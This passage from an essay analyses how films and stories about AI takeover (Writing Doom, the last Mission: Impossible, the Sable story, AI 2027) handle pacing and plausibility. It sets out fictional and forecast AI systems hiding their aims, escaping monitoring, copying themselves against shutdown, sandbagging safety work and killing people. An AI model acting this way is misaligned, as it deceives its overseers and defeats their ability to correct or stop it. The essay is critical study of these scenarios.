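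The ant comparison explains why the contest would be hopeless. But ants had no say in whether people would exist, whereas an ASI will exist only if people build one, and that difference matters for the film's ending.

### The plots they try first

Over the next few minutes, the writers raise the usual objections to the idea that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Most of these objections would also work as thriller plots, so when one fails, the writers lose a possible storyline for the season.

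Jerry doubts that a machine can want anything. Max replies with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, which is in effect trained to maximize its chance of winning. A far more general system with the same goal might take over the world's computers and electricity to learn more chess, and millions of people would starve as supply chains failed. Max says the same would happen if the goal were to cure cancer by testing every possible drug. His argument gives the AI a motive without malice, much as Russell's does, so the writers cannot easily write a villain's speech for it.

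Max uses an analogy to explain why people might not be able to control the system by watching it and switching it off when it misbehaves. He asks the others to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is cleverer than the child and knows the child is watching, so a thief will behave perfectly until he controls the business. The child may even prefer the thief, because an honest guardian would forbid ice cream for dinner. Researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops pretending. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that she had left this idea out of her first draft. About a week before the shoot, a second adviser said that without it the script was interesting but didn't really worry him.

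The most promising idea is a story about deterrence, in which Russia and China each have an ASI and the heroes must stop anyone from deploying one. The show already did this with engineered pandemics in its third season. But Max argues that an ASI could do harm without anyone deploying it, because nobody could keep it locked up, just as Einstein, imprisoned by Neanderthals, would eventually persuade a guard to let him out. Gail thinks nobody would even try to lock it up, since companies already connect their models to the internet to make them more useful.

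### Team Human against Team ASI

With no plot left, the writers in *Writing Doom* turn to a game they use for finding stories. Two sides suggest moves and countermoves, and the writers build the season from the exchange. They first take a poll on who believes an ASI could kill everyone, then swap positions, so Anders and Gail, who are less convinced, have to play the ASI. The human side makes four moves.

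| Team Human's move | The answer |
|---|---|
| Send the heroes to reason with the ASI and ask to change its code | It refuses |
| Change its code by force | It is smarter than the heroes and will stop them. Once it has internet access, it will copy itself onto a million hard drives |
| Turn off its power until people work out what to do | It will have hidden its intentions until it was too powerful to stop, and its copies will carry on |
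| Turn off the power grid everywhere | Nobody could persuade the whole world to do this at once against an enemy they cannot see. The ASI may already be able to keep the grid running, or may simply kill everyone first |

The first answer is the only one that the writers argue about at length. Someone says that an ASI clever enough to take over would realise it had a bad goal. Gail has already pointed out that genes made people enjoy sex because it produces children, yet people who understand this still use condoms. She adds that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Anders, who loves music, makes a similar point about harmony. The human sense of harmony may have begun as a way to judge surroundings by the sound of running water or birdsong, yet nobody would give up music because it evolved from something else. An ASI might value its own strange goal just as much, and destroy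 humanity as lightly as a person cuts down a tree to make a guitar.

In an ordinary series, each of these moves would fill an episode or more, and the heroes would learn from each failure. Here they learn nothing that helps, because the ASI has always thought of the move already. One of the writers complains that the other side can't keep playing the "smartass" card. This is a fair complaint about storytelling, because an audience would soon tire of the same answer, but it is a weak objection to the argument, since the opponent is by definition smarter.

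Jerry asks how the ASI would kill everyone. Max can't tell him, and compares the problem to playing the chess engine Stockfish. He doesn't know which moves it will make, only that it will beat him. Shepherd, who admits to borrowing her best lines, thinks the comparison came from a TED talk, possibly Yudkowsky's.

The chess comparison is less conclusive than it sounds, because both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A strong human can beat an engine that starts without its queen, and a new ASI would start with no factories, no army and no legal right to own anything, so skill alone would not settle the result. Max answers this by using the five-year-old's company to argue that the ASI would avoid an open contest until it had gathered enough resources. His case that resisting a strike would be hopeless therefore depends on long and successful preparation, during which the humans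 would still have the advantage if they knew they were in a contest. The writers also never ask who would keep the power stations running after the ASI had killed everyone, a problem that Branwen's critics and AI Impacts raised.

Viewers noticed how little Max could say. Pluimers (2025), in a blog post also titled *Writing Doom*, collected comments on the film, including one from a viewer who rewrote the scene. In it, Max writes down a possible plan for Gail to read, tells her never to reveal it and gets Jerry to agree to that rule. Gail reads it, sees that it would work and is horrified. Jerry asks to look, and Max and Gail both refuse. The solution is neat because the audience needs only Gail's reaction, so no scriptwriter has to think like a superintelligence.

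### Dropping the "super"

By the end of the game, one writer protests that the fight isn't fair. Another agrees and says that Western stories train people to believe they can win every fight. The team's job is to invent an enemy that the heroes can defeat with some struggle, "just enough for a season". In real life people sometimes just lose, which doesn't make a story.

The writers could still cheat, and one suggests giving the ASI an off switch and sending the heroes up a tower to throw a MacGuffin, an object that everyone in the plot is chasing, into a volcano. But that isn't the kind of show they make. After a phone call, the producers tell them to "drop the super" and do a normal AI story.

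The producers' solution is the old one of making the antagonist weaker, but the writers consider setting the story before the antagonist exists. Shepherd has explained that the series normally takes place about twenty years in the future. In the last scene, one of the team suggests moving it to the present, "when we still have a bit of time", and making the season about preventing anyone from developing an ASI, at least until people know what they are doing. The heroes might try to stop the arms race between developers. One person warns that a ceasefire does not always calm a conflict, and another replies that it would give people time to study how these systems think. They also discuss international cooperation and building an ASI that is actually good. The film ends after they agree to workshop the idea.

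The writers therefore never have to make their ASI beatable. It keeps all the power Max has claimed for it but never appears. John and Kate in *Terminator 3* also try to prevent a takeover, but they have only hours and are already too late.

### A struggle between people and an argument

Shepherd used a single room partly because she could not have filmed anything complicated before the contest closed. She also told the Future of Life Institute that no spectacular film had ever made her afraid of AI, whereas watching clever, composed people follow the arguments and fail to find a way out did frighten her. A big action sequence would also have reminded viewers of *The Terminator*, and she already worried about sounding slightly mad.

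To prepare, Shepherd rewatched Sidney Lumet's *12 Angry Men* (1957), in which one juror slowly persuades the other eleven to doubt that a young man is guilty. The middle of her own film works similarly. Jerry wants a villain for his season, and Max's arguments keep getting in his way. Shepherd described the other three writers as the battleground between Jerry and Max. She gave each of them something that would help them understand, such as music for Anders, and made them different generations so that viewers would hear their own doubts from someone they could identify with.

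The argument between the five writers gives her a second act without the compromises that staging a takeover would require. It unfolds at about the speed of real life, so she doesn't have to stretch it out. Its outcome is uncertain because people can change their minds, which no hero can make Russell's machine do. All five characters also witness everything that happens, because the action consists of their reasoning with each other.

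Shepherd had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and believed she understood the subject. Then she wrote a line in which a character proposes turning the machine off, and found she half agreed with it. Whenever she didn't understand something, she gave her doubt to a character and read until she could write the reply.

The weakness of this method is that an author also decides who wins an argument. Nobody at the table knows as much about AI as Max does, so the doubts come from people who can't challenge him on technical points. Shepherd's interviewer asked whether she had considered adding a second, sceptical expert. She replied that two experts might talk only to each other, and that she would have been including counter-arguments she thought too weak just for balance. Max does admit at one point that the arguments are "really fuzzy", a line she added because an adviser told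 her to.

Shepherd said she could have made an equally good film about how AI risk doesn't matter, and that knowing this made her uneasy about fiction with a message. She is also less sure of disaster than Max is. According to the contest's brief, humanity should expect to "lose control by default" if it creates agents more capable than humans in every way. Max uses the same phrase, and Shepherd recalled pasting a line from the brief's web page into the script. The judges were partly rewarding a film for how well it delivered the institute's own message, so the prize is better evidence that the film is clear and entertaining than that its argument is right.

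### What a story set beforehand distorts

A season about prevention needs a point of no return that viewers can recognise when it comes. The heroes might have to reach a laboratory before somebody starts the final training run, for example. But the writers have just agreed that an ASI would seem helpful until nobody could stop it, so the heroes could already be too late and see no sign of it. Vinge expected researchers to pass that point while they thought they were adjusting a few settings, and Branwen's researcher passes it with a run too small to need approval. There might be no such point if control passed to machines gradually, as in the first of Paul Christiano's scenarios.

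Such a season also needs decision-makers whom the heroes can meet in person. Spies can persuade, threaten or arrest a minister or the head of a company, and the outcome of *AI 2027* likewise depends on a committee's decision. In *Writing Doom* itself, a single telephone call with the producers gets rid of the superintelligence, but no one has that kind of authority over an arms race. Each company or government may want to stop only if the others do, and a hero who convinced one of them might just give a rival the lead. The warning about ceasefires suggests that the writers know this, but their viewers could still conclude that persuading the right person would be enough.

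A long-running series can create another false impression, that someone will always hold off the takeover. The writers can threaten the world again next year if the heroes win, but by their own reasoning the series is over if the heroes lose. Writers who want another season will therefore keep postponing the takeover, and viewers may come to expect this. Successful prevention is also hard to show because nothing happens, so viewers cannot tell a disaster the heroes prevented from one that was never going to happen.

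Even the suggestion that the world still has "a bit of time" may soon be out of date. Max puts the arrival of superintelligence between 2030 and 2070, but the contest brief cites AI researchers who saw a 10 per cent chance of a comparable system by 2027, about three years after the contest. A television season can take one or two of those years to reach the screen.

### The case for setting it there

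If Max is right about the strike, human choices matter only before it. A writer who wants people to affect the outcome must set the story in that period or pretend that the ASI is weaker than it is. Before the strike, people can fail and try again, and no one knows how things will end. All of this is also true of the real world, so the writer doesn't have to invent a law of physics, as Vinge did, or a time machine.

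Setting the story before the takeover also points viewers towards more useful action. Someone guided by *The Terminator* would train for a war after the attack, while someone guided by the writers' new season would look at research and agreements between governments while both could still make a difference. The second viewer might, however, overestimate how much one official can do. The advantage is also smaller if a real takeover would be slow or easy to reverse, because people's choices would still matter during it.

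It is unclear whether the season would be any good. Shepherd ends the film just as the writers begin to plan it, and negotiations and laboratory research are hard to make exciting for several hours of television. She has since told a short story of this kind in *Seat at the Table*, a film in which a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets Liam, its main AI system, whom she imagines as a polite and very clever child. The company's co-founder believes that the latest version is too dangerous to release. The decision rests with Eva's father, whom she can talk to at home, and she begins to wonder whether he can control what he has made.

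When she announced that film, Shepherd wrote that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". Hopeful pictures of the future barely motivated her either, so she planned to try "making prevention sexy" in her next project. Her criticism fits *Writing Doom*, where the writers spend nearly the whole film establishing that people cannot win and only the last moments on what people might do before the takeover. A viewer who finds Max convincing may have given up by the time the writers decide to set the story earlier.

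## Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning, a takeover with a countdown

In Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time, and the heroes know that it will finish in four days. The film cost an estimated $300 million or more and lasts 170 minutes, which McQuarrie can fill because the takeover is gradual and has a known deadline. To trap the Entity as it is about to start a nuclear war, the heroes have to bring three MacGuffins together within a tenth of a second. In *Writing Doom*, a short film released seven months earlier, television writers refuse to have their heroes save the world by throwing a MacGuffin into a volcano.

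### Nine arsenals in four days

The Entity first appeared in *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), in which it spread through the world's computer networks and could falsify anything people saw or heard on a digital device. The sequel begins two months later. According to Fandom's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, governments have declared martial law, and a cult of "acolytes" expects the Entity to rebuild civilisation after an apocalypse. The spy Ethan Hunt, played by Tom Cruise, gets a device that lets him communicate directly with the Entity. The Entity shows him a nuclear war and reveals that it will control all nuclear arsenals within four days.

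According to Film Obsessive, early in the film several smaller countries have already lost their weapons, and only Britain, Russia, China and the United States still control theirs. The Entity then advances in stages, which gives the human characters time to act between them.

| The Entity's progress | What people have time to do |
|---|---|
| Four large powers still hold out | Hunt gathers a team, surrenders to the American government and persuades President Sloane to lend him an aircraft carrier |
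| The large powers lose control one by one | The team finds out where a Russian submarine sank, and Hunt dives to the wreck to fetch the Entity's original source code |
| Only the American arsenal is left | Sloane and her advisers argue about what to do, and the team travels to South Africa |
| The American arsenal falls too, but nothing launches yet | Hunt fights his way across two biplanes while the others deal with a bomb and set a trap |

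The film compresses four days into 170 minutes, a factor of about 34, or somewhat more because the countdown starts after the opening scenes. An editor can easily handle that rate. Each lost arsenal works like one of Branwen's headings, showing the audience how far the takeover has gone without anyone having to explain the technology.

Because the Entity advances slowly, Sloane has a choice that a sudden seizure would have denied her. Her advisers want to launch first against every country whose weapons the Entity controls. GamesRadar+'s *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained* adds that one of the proposed targets is in the United States, as a gesture of goodwill to the others. Sloane refuses and orders her own missiles offline. One of her bodyguards, apparently an acolyte, tries to shoot her, and a general dies stopping him. According to GamesRadar+, the Entity controls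 eight of the nine arsenals, while Fandom says it also seizes the ninth, despite Sloane's order.

An AI able to plan ahead would have little reason to take the arsenals one at a time. Once it has visibly taken one, the other governments know what is coming and can disconnect their missiles, as Sloane tries to do when hers are the last. It would do better to gain access to all nine and reveal nothing until it was ready.

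McQuarrie does give the Entity a reason to wait at the end. It wants to shelter from the war in the Doomsday Vault, a bunker in South Africa that holds a billion gigabytes of important data, and it won't launch until it is safe there. It demands access from Hunt, which also explains why it talks to him. This is a sensible weakness, but the AI Impacts objection still applies, because after a nuclear war the Entity would have to rely on surviving acolytes or machines to power the vault. Without that weakness, the countdown would have no final hour. But viewers of the film could easily come away expecting a real takeover to have a public deadline and a pause before the end.

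### A tenth of a second

Hunt's plan depends on three objects. The first is the "podkova", the module from the submarine that contains the source code. The second is a "poison pill", hostile software that Hunt's friend Luther wrote before his death. The third is a data drive that Luther also built. When Hunt connects the first two, the Entity will flee into the drive, mistaking it for the vault's computers. Grace, a former pickpocket on Hunt's team, then has to pull the drive out before the Entity can leave.

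Grace has 100 milliseconds, according to GamesRadar+ and ComingSoon's *Mission: Impossible 8 Ending*, though Fandom puts it at a few hundredths of a second. Hunt tells her it is the "blink of an eye", according to Hollywood Halftime's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. Blinks last about 100 to 400 milliseconds, so only the quickest would fit within 100.

People who have to press a button as soon as a light comes on usually take 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. Grace has a tenth of a second, so if she waited for a signal that the Entity was inside, she would take at least twice as long as she has, even before pulling the drive free. Athletics rules also assume that nobody can react in less than a tenth of a second, so a sprinter who pushes off sooner than that after the gun has made a false start.

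Grace could succeed by anticipating the moment Hunt connects the poison pill. Drummers and batters can time a movement to within a few hundredths of a second, but they have a beat to follow or a ball to watch. Hunt is falling under a burning parachute and connects the pill when he can. If Grace could predict the moment only to within five seconds and pulled at random within that window, she would have one chance in fifty. McQuarrie doesn't hide how unlikely Luther's plan is. The film gives it a "one in a trillion" chance, as /Film's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained* notes.

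Luther could also have given the job to a switch. The safety switch in a household fuse box can cut the current in about 40 milliseconds, and it has no network connection for the Entity to interfere with. McQuarrie has a person do it by hand because the whole film sets bodies against software. Film Comment's *Impossible Reality* (2025) describes the film as a celebration of the human body's struggle against technology. The BFI's *Could this be Ethan Hunt's last hurrah?* notes that the final chase uses old biplanes because they have never been online, and treats the AI as a stand-in for computer-generated effects and streaming.

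That tenth of a second would last almost 28 hours for a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, like the prisoner in Vinge's essay. At that speed, the Entity would have more than a day to discover that it was in a data drive and leave. Grace wins because the script has a machine that outwitted every government react no faster than a person.

McQuarrie keeps the decisive moment brief instead of stretching it into an act. /Film reports that the finale in South Africa takes up almost the entire last hour, but nearly all of that time is spent on problems that unfold at a human pace. Hunt climbs from one biplane to another to take the poison pill from Gabriel, the Entity's former human agent, who now wants to control it himself. Three of the team try to limit the blast of Gabriel's nuclear bomb, and another operates on a colleague's collapsed lung. These scenes have time, a contest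 and witnesses, and most of them would play the same way if the threat were a stolen missile instead of an AI.

The drive also gives the takeover a single point of failure. The Entity has spread so far that Sloane's advisers believe destroying it would also destroy "cyberspace", yet it ends up in an object that Grace can hand to Hunt in a London crowd. The world's power goes off briefly and comes back. A single target might be realistic early on, when an AI could still exist in only one copy, as Branwen's Clippy does on its first night. It makes much less sense for an AI that already runs through the world's networks, as the heroes of *Terminator 3* learn in their bunker. A viewer who took McQuarrie's version as a guide would put too much faith in finding the right object, even at the last minute.

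### An antagonist that nobody can see

McQuarrie was thinking about an AI villain well before chatbots made the subject popular. /Film's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission: Impossible 7 – Dead Reckoning's AI Bad Guy To The Cold War* quotes a Collider interview in which he dates the earliest conversations to 2018 or 2019. The series had already used nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and he was looking for the next one.

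The first difficulty was deciding what the Entity should look like. Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7's Entity* describes its form in *Dead Reckoning* as a swirling pattern of white light, like a screensaver, with a recurring sound. McQuarrie changed the original colour to avoid comparisons with the Eye of Sauron, the burning eye in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Explaining the Entity was harder. McQuarrie shot *The Final Reckoning* to be non-linear so that he could move certain important scenes nearer the beginning, but he saw as soon as he assembled it that it didn't work. Cruise told him to put the events in order, and that failed too. In remarks quoted by ScreenCrush, McQuarrie said that whichever scene came first had people "talking about the Entity before you knew what the Entity was", so he added a new opening to reintroduce the Entity. Cameron had to convey the same information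 in *The Terminator*, and he had a frightened soldier explain it in a car park. McQuarrie couldn't use a character who had lived through the takeover, because it was still going on.

Several critics thought the Entity remained an abstraction. Engadget's *Mission: Impossible should never have gone full sci-fi* called it a "simplistic villain" and complained that characters talk about its cult and its power over truth, but the film never shows how it affects people around the world. Douthat (2025), in *Cruising Time*, also found it underdeveloped. Buckmaster, in *From dread to déjà vu*, regretted that the sequel replaced the first film's anxiety about AI with stunts.

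The same website reviewed the first film more warmly. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* called the Entity "truly one for the ages" and dwelt on its ability to erase a man from surveillance footage or invent a history. The reviews may differ because the films cover different stages of the takeover. In *Dead Reckoning* the Entity is still preparing, and it deceives characters on screen, so viewers can watch it being clever. In the sequel it mostly collects arsenals and waits while the human villains do the fighting.

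The countdown did frighten at least one viewer. CinemaBlend's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Blindsided Me With Two Of My Biggest Fears* describes its writer leaving the film still "spiraling" and finding nuclear war and an AI takeover newly plausible. A thinly drawn villain can apparently still be an alarming threat, although much of the fear here may have come from the warheads.

### The 117th attempt

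Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, written by Matthew Robinson and released in American cinemas in February 2026, also has a countdown, but its hero can restart it. The hero, a dishevelled man, walks into a Los Angeles diner and says he comes from a future in which a superintelligence has destroyed humanity. He believes that some combination of the customers can prevent this, and he is on his 117th attempt to find it.

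The *Terminator* films also rely on time travel, but each journey in them sets up one chase. Verbinski's hero can fail, return to the same evening and choose different people. A sudden takeover normally leaves no room in the second act for the hero to learn from defeat, because defeat ends the story. Returning to the same evening gives him that chance. In *Edge of Tomorrow* (2014), Cruise plays a soldier who dies in battle over and over, and the audience watches him improve. Verbinski stays with a single attempt for almost the whole film and conveys the earlier ones through what the hero already knows. For example, he can warn his recruits that a random enemy will soon turn up, and that in previous attempts it has been anything from trained mercenaries to a million rats.

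His target is a nine-year-old boy who is building the AI in a house nearby. The man thinks AI will arrive whatever anyone does, so he only wants to install safety protocols before it becomes conscious. The AI's defences include teenagers controlled by their phones, hired gunmen and a giant centaur made of kittens. Ingrid, a children's entertainer who is allergic to electronics, eventually reaches the boy. He tries to win her over in a virtual world, but she refuses and installs the protocol.

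The survivors celebrate until the man senses that something is wrong and uses his time machine to leave. Ingrid then realises that the AI has tricked them. Its strategy suits a superintelligence better than anything the Entity does, since it wins by letting people think they have already made it safe. Verbinski can also use the twist more easily than *Terminator 3* could, because the man returns to the diner and begins attempt 118. His new plan is to infect the whole world with Ingrid's allergy.

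Simple arithmetic shows how much the repetition changes. If one attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a one per cent chance each time, 117 attempts give about a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The man's odds should improve faster than that because he remembers what went wrong, but people facing an actual takeover would have only one attempt, with a one per cent chance of success.

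This is a central point of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which argues that people have to make a dangerously capable AI safe on the "first critical try", since a failure would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Researchers can practise on weaker systems beforehand, but it is disputed whether those lessons would carry over to a much stronger one. The man in the diner doesn't face that question, because he practises on the catastrophe itself. Without his time machine, attempt 117 would have ended with the survivors celebrating and nobody doing anything more about the AI.

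## The Sable story and AI 2027, which add a middle

Yudkowsky put his argument about the first critical try to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky had once imagined everyone on Earth dying within the same second, but Sable takes about three years to win. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from April 2025, nearly as long passes between an AI's first plot against its makers and the deaths of almost everyone.

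In both stories the AI lacks something it needs, such as computers, trust or factories, and much of the plot follows its efforts to get it. This gives the stories a second act without giving humanity a victory. McQuarrie slowed the Entity down so that his heroes could catch it, but Sable wins even though it takes its time.

### A night, three years and a week

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the story's three chapters. In "Realization", a company called Galvanic has just trained Sable and wants to see what it can do. Engineers run it for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips and give it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved question about prime numbers. Sable reasons mostly in long strings of numbers rather than words. About 13,000 of its parallel lines of thought work on the mathematics, while the rest look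 for knowledge and better ways of thinking. After an hour, its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer detect a thought about escape.

Sable has no direct access to the internet, but it knows that Galvanic will retrain it in the morning and strengthen whatever patterns of thought produced good answers. It therefore includes the thoughts it wants to keep in its solutions. It proves a few modest theorems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone, because a proof would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, retrain Sable and release it to corporate customers a few days later.

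"Expansion" covers most of the next three years. Copies of Sable on the customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal a complete copy from Galvanic and obtain 2,000 chips on which it can run unwatched. Sable then tries to make itself more intelligent but has the same problem as its makers. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand, so it settles for secretly replacing a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public. It spends two months quietly gathering money, human helpers and robots. After another three months its main worry is rival AI projects, which it sabotages, except for a few military laboratories that it can't reach because they have no outside connections.

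Sable still needs people to maintain its infrastructure, so instead of killing everyone, it designs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The infection feels like a mild cold, but a month later it causes several kinds of cancer at once. Only the public version of Sable can work out personalised cures fast enough, so people give it every suitable chip in the world. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died, and robots are taking over the work of the dead. A year after that, the cancers return. After another year, the narrator addresses the reader, whose AI doctor has just diagnosed them with cancer.

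In "Ascension", three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals, and it rapidly becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it learns to build microscopic factories, which soon copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably kills the remaining people on purpose, but they say people could also die as a side effect, when waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans. Machines then spread to other stars.

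### Why the story has a second act

Sable becomes a superintelligence only in the last chapter. In "Expansion" it faces obstacles much as a screenwriter's hero does, and it needs money, hardware, allies and time. The human characters struggle too, but against cancer, and they don't know that Sable caused it. Every advance they make also helps their real opponent, because making the cure-finding program more efficient improves Sable. John and Kate in *Terminator 3* are similarly wrong about what their efforts can achieve, but they know what they are trying to stop.

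The long middle also answers the AI Impacts objection that an AI would doom itself by killing the people who run its power stations, because Sable waits until it has robots to replace them.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they added this chapter for the reader's benefit. On the book's website, under *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could have succeeded. The story would then have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. They consider this entirely plausible and compare it to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb, but they thought readers would find such a sudden change hard to believe.

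In another answer, *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to the story's details. They expect the real future to be full of strange developments that would each seem absurd in a story. Someone describing social media or obesity to people in 1925 would first have to explain most of modern life. Yudkowsky and Soares left out that kind of strangeness, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They set it in the near future because that was easier to write, not because they were sure of the date.

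In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, a novelist and AI safety researcher, gives another reason for the slow pace. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost, to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The story can therefore still persuade readers who expect a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares weaken their AI to argue that people would lose even to a limited one, whereas Hollywood writers do it so that people can win.

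### Forty minutes of video

AI in Context, a video channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute film that also had to explain the book's main arguments. The channel listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explained that it needed a simpler plot and wanted Sable to resemble the AI systems people already use.

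In the book, Sable is a single mind spread over 200,000 chips, and it performs better the more chips it has. In the video, it runs as many separate copies and reasons in tokens, the pieces of words that current language models work with, instead of strings of 16,384 numbers. It also retrains itself directly, so the video leaves out the book's scheme in which Sable hides thoughts in its mathematics for Galvanic to strengthen. AI in Context simplified or cut other complications in the plot, such as the large set of mathematical problems and the several waves of the pandemic. It also changed the parts about Sable's humanlike long-term memory and the specialised versions of itself that Sable builds.

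Several of these cuts remove obstacles or the clever ways round them. The story still has the same ending, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it could have been much shorter. AI in Context says it wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous without any major breakthrough, and that it meant no criticism of the book's choices.

The page numbers in the list's quotations help show how Yudkowsky and Soares pace the story. The 16-hour run starts around page 119 and is still going on page 128, so each page covers about an hour and a half. SuperSummary quotes a description of the microscopic factories from page 153. If both sources used the same edition, the three years in between take up about 25 pages, or about six weeks per page.

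Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Sable has more than a trillion thoughts during the run. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all, or about three months for every second of the run. Yet most of the story moves at the pace of business and medicine, where readers know roughly how long things take. Yudkowsky could have told the whole night from Sable's side, as he told the escape from the aliens' computer from the humans' side in "That Alien Message".

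### Objections to the plot

The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had already tried to solve the same problem when he reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten. He found the book impressive overall but disliked the Sable story. He objected mainly to the technique that makes Sable more intelligent when it runs on more chips, which he called a "deus ex machina". The technique lets a single AI go from safe to dangerous in one night, whereas most of the researchers he considers moderate expect many competing AIs to become more capable over several years. Alexander argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think something like it is likely, they should have defended it at length. If they don't, he couldn't see why they had used it "besides to rig the game in their favor".

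On their website, they partly reply by listing other ways the story could have begun. In one, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy, and people patch each problem as it appears, until on an ordinary Tuesday the machines become able to take over together if they tried. These alternatives show that the argument doesn't need the technique, but they don't answer Alexander's question about why the story includes it.

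AI in Context removed the technique and kept the ending, but its Sable also thinks in something close to words, which its makers could read. *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, says that if advanced AIs still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would find it much easier to notice hidden aims, and its story would be more optimistic. The video's version is closer to current technology, but it needs a better explanation of why nobody noticed Sable's aims.

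Alexander also complained that the story has too many twists. Sable has to smuggle its thoughts into a consumer product, steal cryptocurrency, recruit people who believe it is their boyfriend and release a virus, and at each step a reader can decide the story sounds crazy. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from around 2005, who assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to give an untested AI control of anything. In his view, companies will do so because it makes economic sense, and an AI would not need hacking or a plague to get that control.

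His complaint points to a drawback of adding a middle. Each obstacle needs a way round it, which is another event readers have to believe. A story that went straight from the overnight run to the superintelligence would give readers fewer events to doubt, although many would doubt the leap itself.

Harms was answering Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, in which she objected to the argument more than the plot. She thought the argument relied on an intelligence explosion that the book barely explained. If progress were gradual, she wrote, people would have more than one chance to get things right. Harms replied with the argument about the first critical try. He compared the situation to detecting an asteroid too late to launch more than one mission, however much people already knew about spacecraft.

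In the story, Harms's side of this disagreement turns out to be right. Galvanic has tested half a dozen safeguards on earlier models, and all of them worked, but the relevant one fails when Sable begins to think in a new way. This illustrates Harms's point clearly but, like the failed alarms in Branwen's story, it is not evidence that safeguards would fail in reality.

Other readers ask whether the world could block particular steps, perhaps with stricter checks on laboratories or better computer security. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares welcome extra time but doubt that such measures would save anyone. They argue that a superintelligence would look for another way, and might found its own religion or have robots build it a secret laboratory. They conclude that people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before it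 exists.

That reply suits the Sable of chapter 9 better than that of chapter 8. For three years Sable is not a superintelligence, and it cannot enter some laboratories because they have no outside connections. Similar precautions elsewhere might have delayed it or forced it to take bigger risks. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a delay is useful only if people use it, but the slow middle they added makes defences look more useful than they believe they are.

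### How AI 2027 slows down as its AIs speed up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team that wrote *AI 2027*. The other members were Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They say on the scenario's website that their goal is predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the situation so far, then scrapped the result and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

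A forecast in this form has a built-in difficulty, which Lifland discussed on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements about the future are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine, even when a particular detail is unlikely. The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland and their colleagues say that its dates are close to their mode, the single most likely outcome, while their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. (In July 2025 they moved one of the underlying forecasts back by a year and a half.)

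The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AIs to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind. The story has twenty date headings, with five covering mid-2025 to the end of 2026, one for each month of 2027, and one each for 2028, 2029 and 2030.

AI 2027 therefore spends longer on each month as the AIs speed up. It measures their effect with a multiplier, which compares OpenBrain's progress in developing better methods with the progress it would make without AI. In some months of 2027, the company makes as much progress as it would in years without AI.

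| Month of 2027 | One month of work equals | What happens among people |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 months | OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, from the public |
| March | 4 months | Engineers build Agent-3, whose reasoning humans can no longer read directly |
| June | 10 months | Researchers go to bed and wake to another week of progress |
| August | 25 months | The White House considers plans for a rogue AI and for attacks on Chinese data centres |
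| September | 50 months | The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company |

The time periods in Branwen's section headings get longer as Clippy gets further ahead of people, and the last three headings have no text under them. In *AI 2027*, the periods get shorter while people can still affect the outcome, then longer once people no longer can.

The human characters have plenty to do in the meantime. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. OpenBrain's safety team tests its models with faked opportunities to misbehave and with probes that look for suspicious patterns inside them. In September the team finds warning signs. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Probes also suggest that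 it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each sign could be a false alarm, and Agent-4 already runs much of the company, including its computer security.

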